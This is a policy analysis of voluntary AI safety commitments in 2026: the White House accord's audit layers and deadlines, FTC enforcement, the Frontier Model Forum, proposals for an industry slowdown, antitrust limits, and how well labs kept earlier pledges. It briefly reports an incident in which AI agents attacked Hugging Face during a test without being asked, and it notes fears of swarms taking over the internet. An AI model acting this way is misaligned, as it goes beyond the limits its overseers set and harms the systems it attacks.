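Much of the accord reads as advice. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" have four layers of controls and audits. They use the firmer "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and set standards. Martin finds the accord less detailed than the pledges companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. The signatories did make a promise, though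 a vague one, when they wrote that each of them was "committed to doing this" whether or not the law required it, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The bottom layer is a set of internal controls. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. The monitoring should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company should make sure that its models don't hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways. The signatories set no limit on how dangerous a model may become. If a company found that a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, it could add a filter and continue, judging for itself whether the filter was good enough.

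Next, an internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Banks similarly have risk managers check on traders. This arrangement works only if the checkers can overrule people under pressure to make money. The accord does not settle whether the team could delay a release or which executive it would answer to.

An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". This is a narrower question than whether they are adequate. If a company intended to check one conversation in a thousand for signs of misuse and did so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control was operating as intended, even if it missed nearly all the misuse. Under the stricter Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill published in June, government-licensed organisations would also judge whether a company's precautions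 were adequate for catastrophic risks, according to Transformer.

The accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard points out, so a company could choose and pay an auditor it expected to be lenient. The accord also doesn't require the company to publish the findings or send them to the government. Financial audits are similar in that the client pays the auditor, but American law requires listed companies to publish the auditor's opinion, and regulators can punish the auditor for bad work.

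Finally, an independent committee of the board should oversee these measures, receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems. Its members could not easily claim later that they were unaware of them. But independence is hard to guarantee in a company with a dominant shareholder. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who displease him. The signatories also set no penalty for a company whose committee never meets or ignores the reports.

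### The deadlines set in December

The accord had no deadlines. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of federal officials to coordinate policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Later that month, Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that the force had adopted its charter. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. One vice chair is Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" during the dispute with Anthropic.

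The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and that evening the White House published the dates they had agreed on (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). SpaceX represented xAI, which it now owns. The verbs in the table come from the White House statement that CNA (2026) quotes.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | Verb |
|---|---|---|
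| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce its process and timetable for putting controls in place | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | Will aim to |

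These dates make the accord easier to check, because a company either has an auditor on 31 December or it doesn't. However, Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The sequence is also odd, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need standards for the controls the auditors will examine. The board committees are due on the same day as the standards, so a committee that met in mid-January might have little to review. Because the standards are internal, each of the six companies could adopt a different minimum.

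If the task force's 120 days run from 4 October, its report is due around 1 February, the day after the last of these deadlines. That would give the companies a reason to meet the deadlines, since missing one could strengthen the case for binding rules just as officials were deciding what to recommend.

### How a broken promise could become illegal

The accord has no enforcement mechanism of its own, but a public promise can have legal consequences under consumer-protection law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a claim, even a voluntary one, as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions.

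The FTC has used this power to enforce voluntary promises before. American companies could once sign up to European privacy principles called Safe Harbor, and the FTC brought cases against dozens that falsely claimed to participate. In 2012 it settled charges that Facebook, now Meta, had broken its privacy promises to users. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating the 2012 order.

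The FTC would have a fairly simple case if one of the six companies told customers in February that an independent auditor was checking its safety controls when it had hired nobody. The statement would be false, and customers might well rely on it. A case over the accord's statement that companies "should" have robust controls would be much harder, since a company can have weak controls and still believe it should have robust ones. Breaking a promise to "aim to" hold a meeting carries nearly as little legal risk. The FTC would also have to show that customers, and not only the president, were likely to be misled. The companies' legal risk therefore depends largely on what they say in their own advertising and policies.

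The current FTC is fairly receptive to such cases. It has cut back on enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies for false claims about them, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is also investigating several leading AI companies after the summer's break-ins and expects to compel executives to testify. The investigation became public the day after the accord but had been under way for weeks.

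Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, attended the September lunch and is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. The dominant member can therefore largely decide whether a broken promise has consequences, and it might be more lenient with companies it likes. State attorneys general provide some protection against that, because most states have similar laws and don't need federal permission to use them.

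### How much was new

Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, claims that every signatory already had all four layers, which is probably an overstatement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had safety teams and used outside testers long before September, and OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024. Nvidia and xAI have disclosed less about outside testing, so hiring an auditor may be a bigger change for them.

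Even the auditor may not be entirely a result of the accord. Illinois had already passed a law requiring safety audits that check whether frontier developers follow their own safety frameworks, which is close to what the accord's auditors would do.

Few, if any, of the companies seem to have accepted more than they wanted. Meta's chief executive wrote the draft, and several of the other companies had asked for more.

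| What a signatory had asked for | What the accord contains |
|---|---|
| Google, June: audits of frontier models under government oversight | Audits, with no role for the government |
| OpenAI, June: a federal framework that builds on state laws | A statement that it "may make sense" to make laws later |
| Anthropic, September: outside evaluators working inside the companies | An outside auditor, with no agreed level of access |
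| Anthropic, September: slower development | Nothing |
| Anthropic, September: an antitrust waiver so that labs can cooperate on safety | A promise to meet regularly, but no waiver |

The sources are Hashim for Google's request, Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) for OpenAI's, and Martin and AI Central for Anthropic's. AI Central says that the accord asks for less than any signatory had publicly demanded, but its examples concern only Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration may not be responsible for every omission, since Zuckerberg may have left out anything he didn't want for Meta or thought Trump would reject.

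### Who set the terms

The accord fits Underdal's law quite well if the White House was the least willing party. Trump had just argued for leaving AI alone, and he signed a text that required nothing of his government and little of anyone else. *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (NDTV, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg telling reporters it was "an accord that the whole industry could come to", which is close to a definition of a minimal common position. The White House's reluctance would also explain why its power over the companies did not produce a demanding text. Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies it had just held back, were among those asking for stricter rules, so they didn't need to be pushed.

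There is some evidence that a dominant member made agreement possible. The companies are rivals that disagree about safety, yet six of them accepted the same text within about a week. Trump could also offer some reassurance about antitrust enforcement, which they could not give one another. Competitors who meet to set standards risk antitrust suits, and customers had already filed some over the calls for a slowdown. Martin thinks companies could read the president's signature as a sign that federal enforcers would tolerate the agreement, although it would not stop private plaintiffs. Two months later, the government's task force got the companies to agree on dates. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reportedly been discussing safety for weeks before the lunch, so they might have reached some agreement without Trump, and possibly a stronger one.

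AI Central argues that the signatories wrote the rules for themselves. If Congress made the four layers law, the large companies would already comply, while smaller developers would have to pay for new teams and auditors. Ferguson has likewise accused the leading labs of using safety to build a "moat" against competitors. So far this disadvantage is hypothetical, because the accord imposes no costs on companies that didn't sign. A law could exempt small developers, or require much more of large ones than they promised in September.

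The government's advantage is easier to see. In June it had held back two companies' models without publishing a standard. Altman told officials that these improvised rules were "not our preferred long term model". In return, the companies could have asked for a published review framework, written reasons for any delay, or a right to appeal. The accord contains none of these, so the government kept all the power it had used over the summer, while the companies took on any new duties.

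## Agreements the AI companies make among themselves

The companies that signed the White House accord had already been cooperating on safety for three years without the president's help. Their cooperation mostly consists of sharing information, which requires little sacrifice, but in September 2026 their leaders began to discuss slowing down, which could require a great deal.

### The Frontier Model Forum

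Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. To join, a company had to build and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe, and take part in joint work. The founders defined frontier models as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones, so only their close competitors could qualify.

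The Forum is a non-profit with a small staff. Its members fund it through fees and govern it through a board of their representatives. The founders and several charitable donors put more than $10 million into a fund for outside safety research. Having a staff makes the Forum more formal than the government groups, but the staff work for the members and can't order a company to do anything.

The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete achievement is a March 2025 agreement on sharing information. According to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, every member signed it after the Forum spent a year working out the scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers.

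| What members may share | Examples |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses in models | Ways around a model's safeguards ("jailbreaks"); tampering with training data |
| Threats to models | Who might try to steal or manipulate a model, and how |
| Dangerous capabilities | Evidence that a model can help to make biological weapons, attack computer systems or act on its own |

Suppose a researcher at one lab finds a prompt that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The same prompt may well work on other companies' models. The lab can warn those companies through the Forum so that they can block the prompt before anyone publishes it. But sharing is voluntary, so a lab that doesn't warn the others hasn't broken any promise. The agreement also left out governments and developers that didn't belong to the Forum.

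In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to improve their safeguards. The Forum had also used it to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, meaning questions about biology or cybersecurity that could come from either a scientist or an attacker. It planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it published a paper on reporting and responding to incidents, listed in its *FMF Information Sharing*. The update gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members exchange each year or whether some only receive them.

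There is little public evidence that any one member dominates the Forum. Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest models, but Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and any of these three larger companies could easily pay for the whole Forum. Underdal's law predicts a mild agreement from such a group, and the Forum's agreement, which is voluntary and sets no minimum, is about as mild as possible. The agreement may still be useful. Free riders on a shared warning do the others no harm, as with Schelling's lighthouse. A disaster at one company would also hurt the rest, which gives each a selfish reason to warn its rivals. That reason is weakest for dangerous capabilities, since a lab that describes what its new model can do also tells its competitors how far ahead it is.

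### Project Glasswing

A lab can lead more openly when the others want its model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, its limited release of Mythos. The company thought the model was too good at finding security flaws to release to everyone. Its partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. OpenAI was not a launch partner.

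Anthropic chose the partners and set the terms. The partners could use its Mythos model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. It asked them to share what they learned where they could, and promised to publish its own account within 90 days. The partners had no vote on whom to admit next or when to release the model more widely.

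Glasswing resembles Olson's privileged group more closely than any government agreement on AI does. One member, Anthropic, bore much of the cost, and outsiders benefited too. Anthropic also had selfish reasons to pay, because it gained potential customers and a reputation for caution. Organisations outside the project had to defend themselves without the tool, and only Anthropic could decide whether that was fair.

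Unlike the Forum, Anthropic could punish a partner by cutting off its access. But that power lasts only until another company offers an equally good model, and the government can override it, as the shutdown in June showed.

### The calls for a slowdown in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed that, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

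His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what the others did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law made that difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thought the easiest of these agreements would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A limit on the speed of self-improvement would be among the hardest.

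*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies to Amodei's essay. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed 90 minutes later, and that evening Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Nine hours after the essay appeared, the heads of four leading labs seemed to agree.

They had endorsed rather different things. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Altman went further and promised to admit embedded evaluators. In a longer statement, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically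 On Team Humanity'*, he said that pacing did not mean stopping. He also said that OpenAI now wrote "safety cases", explicit arguments that a training run would be safe, before runs that it expected to make a model much more capable.

A few days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. He compared this work to aviation, where competitors have improved safety together for decades (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The comparison fits shared tests and accident reports better than a slowdown, because airlines don't agree to fly less.

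### The proposals of 30 November

The labs spoke again on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* gives more detail. A company would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using one internally. Authorities could block a release posing an unacceptable risk. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum, leaving states free to go further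 in most areas.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), labs would share these limits and prove that their safeguards worked before crossing the next threshold. Hassabis endorsed a much less specific proposal, Burnham's call for a global pact on human control.

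The two detailed proposals overlap, because Amodei would also block models that reached certain thresholds without better safety. But one relies mainly on a waiting period and the other on a limit on capability. With only a waiting period, a company could build a model of any strength if it waited long enough. With only a capability limit, it could move as fast as it liked until it reached the limit, and would then have to stop until it could prove its safeguards. The waiting period is easier to check, since that takes little more than two dates and a record of which model did what. Checking a limit relative to human ability requires an agreed way to measure how far a model exceeds the people who are supposed to control it.

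| Company | What its leader endorsed or proposed | What it said it would do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coordination between companies and governments; a law with five elements | Admit evaluators; wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on stronger ones; delay the next model by six weeks |
| OpenAI | Pacing; a federal framework; shared limits on capability | Admit evaluators; write safety cases before major training runs |
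| Google DeepMind | The direction of Amodei's first essay; a global pact on human control | Nothing specific in these statements |
| xAI | Amodei's call, with the expectation that research would continue | Nothing specific in these statements |

None of this obliged one company to do anything for another, and each could change its mind without consulting the rest. However, the FTC could take action against a company that lied to customers about its evaluators. Anthropic had sold shares to the public on 19 November, so investors could also sue it over false statements that affected the share price. According to VandeHei and Allen, there were no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks between Amodei's first essay and his second.

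Anthropic's delay is the easiest of the promises to measure. The company moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January, to protect it better against theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said it would wait longer if necessary. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make as much progress in the rest of the year as it used to make in 92 weeks. The delay is a real sacrifice for Anthropic, but it slows the company only slightly.

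### Why nobody wants to slow down first

A small example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Each number combines a company's profits with its share of the harm if something goes badly wrong.

| What happens | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 6 | 4 |
| Only the leader slows down | 3 | 7 |
| Only the runner-up slows down | 7 | 2 |
| Both slow down | 8 | 5 |

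The leader prefers to slow down if the runner-up does, because it keeps its lead and faces less risk, getting 8 instead of 7. If the runner-up races, the leader does better by racing too, getting 6 instead of 3. The runner-up does better by racing whatever the leader does. If the leader slows down, racing lets the runner-up overtake it and get 7 instead of 5. If the leader races, the runner-up gets 4 by racing too but only 2 by slowing down. The leader can predict this, so both race and get 6 and 4, although slowing down together would give them 8 and 5.

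A penalty can fix this. If the runner-up lost 3 for racing while the leader slowed down, it would be left with 4 and would prefer the 5 it gets by slowing down. The leader needs no penalty in this example, but it needs to know that the runner-up would be penalized for racing.

A third company, well behind the other two, has different interests, because it gains most from a pause that everyone observes except itself. If it is nine months behind the leader and carries on while the two companies in front stop for three months, it will be only six months behind and will also enjoy the lower risk. Support for a pause from trailing companies is therefore weak evidence that they would slow down too. In September, David Sacks, the president's adviser, counted only Anthropic and OpenAI as being at the frontier. By that count, Musk was supporting restraint mostly by his competitors.

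Competition with China limits a slowdown in the same way. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, and accepts that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead without falling behind. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to protect the lead with export controls on chips, better security against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If Chinese developers depend partly on copying American models, an American slowdown would also slow them somewhat, so democracies may be able to slow down by more than his reasoning suggests.

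80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes the same problem, but also reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. This pause and Anthropic's delay show that a leading lab will sometimes slow down alone. Both were short, as one would expect if a lab loses more by waiting as its rivals catch up.

Anthropic's waiting periods give a rough idea of how much competition matters. The company will wait 14 days on its own, but Amodei would like the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90. Some of that gap may be due to caution about an experiment. The rest looks like the extra time a leader would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

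Amodei also believes that a leader can improve the others' conduct without any agreement. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and says that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He says it works best for the leading company, but being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his own experience. The approach seems more likely to get companies to publish safety reports than to delay products, since researchers may also prefer to work on the most powerful model.

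### What antitrust law allows

The companies could in principle write a contract that punished any company that broke a joint slowdown, but in the United States that would be legally dangerous. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally condemn agreements between competitors to raise prices or restrict output without considering the competitors' reasons. A promise by rivals not to release better products for six months could look like an agreement to restrict output. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

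Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a ban on competitive bidding by a society of professional engineers, which argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument and told the society to take it to Congress. Cooperation on safety had already drawn suspicion in 1969, when the US government accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to avoid competing over them. The programme allegedly slowed safety work rather than the dangerous product, and the companies settled.

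The antitrust risk depends on what the companies discuss. Warning a rival about a jailbreak restricts nobody's output, and the Forum says its procedures are meant to ensure that members comply with antitrust law. A shared test for dangerous knowledge of biology is also fairly safe legally if each company remains free to decide what to do with the results. A company may slow down on its own, even after reading that its rivals hope it will. The legal danger begins when companies promise one another not to train or release a model before a certain date.

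Amodei therefore wanted the government to mediate the labs' discussions or at least make them possible, as a passage quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) shows. Anthropic sought a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The two positions can be reconciled, because OpenAI can hire auditors and write safety cases without anyone's permission, while a joint limit on pace, the second step of Amodei's plan, needs legal protection.

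On 18 September, subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. To win, they would need to show that the companies had agreed on something, not just expressed the same opinion on the same day. The speed of the replies is weak evidence of an agreement, because the leaders could have answered a public essay without consulting each other. The private safety work that Lehane described would probably interest the plaintiffs' lawyers more. Even if the suit fails, it gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep executives away from any discussion of release dates.

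Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, or the enforcement agencies could publish guidance on what they would tolerate. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to withdraw if companies abuse it. But it doesn't stop customers or states from suing, so it would do less to protect an agreement on pace than a discussion of test methods, which hardly needs protection. The government has used both approaches before. In 2014 federal agencies announced that sharing information about cyber threats would not normally raise antitrust concerns, and Congress added an exemption a year later.

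Lawmakers seem more willing to protect information sharing than agreements to slow down. Kitson mentions a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, reportedly part of a defence bill, for a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Much of this data resembles what Forum members already share. The exemption might encourage them to share more, but it wouldn't let them agree to delay a model.

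### The charge of regulatory capture

In a post on 13 September, Sacks accused Amodei and Altman of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The conservative outlet Townhall quoted the post at length in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), an article that supports his view. Sacks told the two men to "go ahead" and slow down, saying they had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. In his view, they were using safety to demand a cartel, weaker product liability and evaluators to police smaller competitors. He also doubted METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff.

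Sacks thinks the payoffs in the example are wrong, because customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably and a company whose model enabled a serious cyberattack could face enormous claims, so caution is good business. If the leader lost very little by slowing down alone, it would do so without a law. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day it announced its delay, which doesn't suggest that investors were alarmed, though they may have been reacting to other news. But liability works poorly for the disasters that worry Amodei most, because no company could pay for damage far greater than everything it owns.

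After the second essay, Sacks argued, in remarks VandeHei and Allen quote, that a large lab with one family of models can absorb the fixed cost of complying with Amodei's rules, but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. A $5 million audit, for example, would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Whether this matters depends on who has to buy the audit. Amodei described a law for frontier developers, which would exempt most custom models unless Congress set the threshold low. Some safety advocates would want it low, because people can remove the safeguards from small models that they download.

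When challenged to slow down alone, Amodei answered that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". This is correct in the example, because the leader can restrain itself but not the runner-up, and a contract between them could break antitrust law. But his argument doesn't show that his particular rules are fair, and a company can sincerely want a law that also suits it.

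Amodei's proposed waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mostly delay Anthropic and OpenAI, which is not what a company trying to capture its regulator would normally request. But if "significantly more capable" meant better than a company's own previous model, a competitor that was catching up would also have to wait, which would protect the leaders' position. The embedded evaluators he proposes would be more independent if the government chose them. His November proposal moved a little in that direction by giving the required tests to public agencies or organisations they license.

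Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Sacks's distrust of Amodei but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Sacks would leave the leading companies to restrain themselves, while Karpf wants them to have less power. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the leading company decide how fast everyone should develop it. A law drafted by Congress after hearing from smaller developers and independent scientists would address much of Karpf's objection. It would address less of Sacks's, because the audits would cost small companies the same no matter who wrote the rules.

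## Whether companies and governments keep these commitments

Most of what the AI companies promised in the autumn of 2026 is not due yet, so the evidence on whether they keep their promises comes from older ones. The oldest set that researchers have scored in full is the one companies made to the Biden White House.

### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the same eight promises. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until laws covering the same issues came into force.

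The July version applied only to models more powerful than every model then available, including GPT-4. A company that was behind could therefore release an untested model without breaking the commitment. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one, so weaker companies could release fewer models untested.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect employees who might steal its models. They answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers. The whole team discussed the rest.

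Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. Scores also varied widely between promises.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help people to identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
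| Do research on risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find dangers, with outside help ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft | 17% or 23% |

The top score is misleading because half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images and got most of these points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%, still the best result for any promise.

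The lowest score, for security, has two values because Wang and colleagues report Palantir's result inconsistently. Their table gives Palantir full marks for protecting model weights, but their text lists it among 11 companies that scored zero. Counting Palantir as zero produces the lower average, though security ranks last with either value.

The companies' results varied widely from question to question. All 16 described what their models could do, information they also use in marketing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

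### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

The promises companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Each signatory promised to assess its models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below a threshold (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). However, each company could choose its own thresholds. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the total had reached 20 by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

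They also promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting all this out, by the Paris summit that month. This is one of the few AI commitments with a deadline and a result that anyone can see. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, shows that 11 of the 20 had published one, although xAI's was a draft. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that METR did not count as full frameworks, and the other seven had published nothing.

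By December 2025 Nvidia had become the 12th signatory with a framework, according to METR. None of the three Chinese signatories had one. The total was still 12 in early 2026, and in July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no framework at Mistral or at Z.ai, the Chinese company that had signed as Zhipu. About 60% of the signatories have therefore kept the promise, and the rest don't seem to have suffered for breaking it.

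The Seoul commitments can't explain all 12 frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before signing. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI published theirs in the ten days or so before the Paris summit or as it opened, which is good evidence that the deadline mattered.

The frameworks' requirements are much less clear. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, from how a company identifies risks to who makes the decisions. The scores were low, and the researchers concluded that the wording was often too vague to predict a company's decisions or to tell whether it had kept its promises.

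### Disputes over particular models

This vagueness makes it hard to settle arguments about individual releases. After the 2023 Bletchley summit, four leading developers were supposed to let the British AI Safety Institute test models before release. By April 2024, three had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. But the companies had not agreed to a date, so they could say they were still working out the details.

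A similar argument followed the release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Google put the model on public sale as an "experimental" version and published a short account of its safety tests some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises on transparency. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Whether Google kept them depends largely on whether an experimental version counts as a release, which the Seoul text doesn't make clear.

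### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, and several have added conditions about what their competitors do. OpenAI added one in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), under which it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and it would have to announce the adjustment publicly.

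Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models became more dangerous. A footnote allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. In 2024 the company widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI.

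Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has three promises that depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| What Anthropic would need to believe | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will | To delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
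| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that costs no more | To make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out a close race against careless rivals, where a promise to delay would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that situation. The leader had the same preferences in the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to slow down.

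OpenAI and Anthropic have opposite defaults when they can't tell how careful their rivals are. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards, because it needs evidence before it can relax them. Anthropic has to keep its existing protections but doesn't have to delay for stronger ones, because that duty applies only once it has evidence about its rivals. This uncertainty is normal in the industry, so the defaults may matter more than the conditions for departing from them.

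Anthropic's main argument for the change is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Williams and Freund agree that this is a real problem. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger a pause. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything. Anthropic itself added regular public reports on risk and a list of safety goals, though it largely judges its own progress.

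The Future of Life Institute reports that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. It asked seven experts to grade nine companies, and one expert described a "moving goalpost". The institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so its choice of what to grade is not neutral. But the changes are easy to confirm because Anthropic, for one, publishes old versions of its policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions in less than three years, five of them from 2026.

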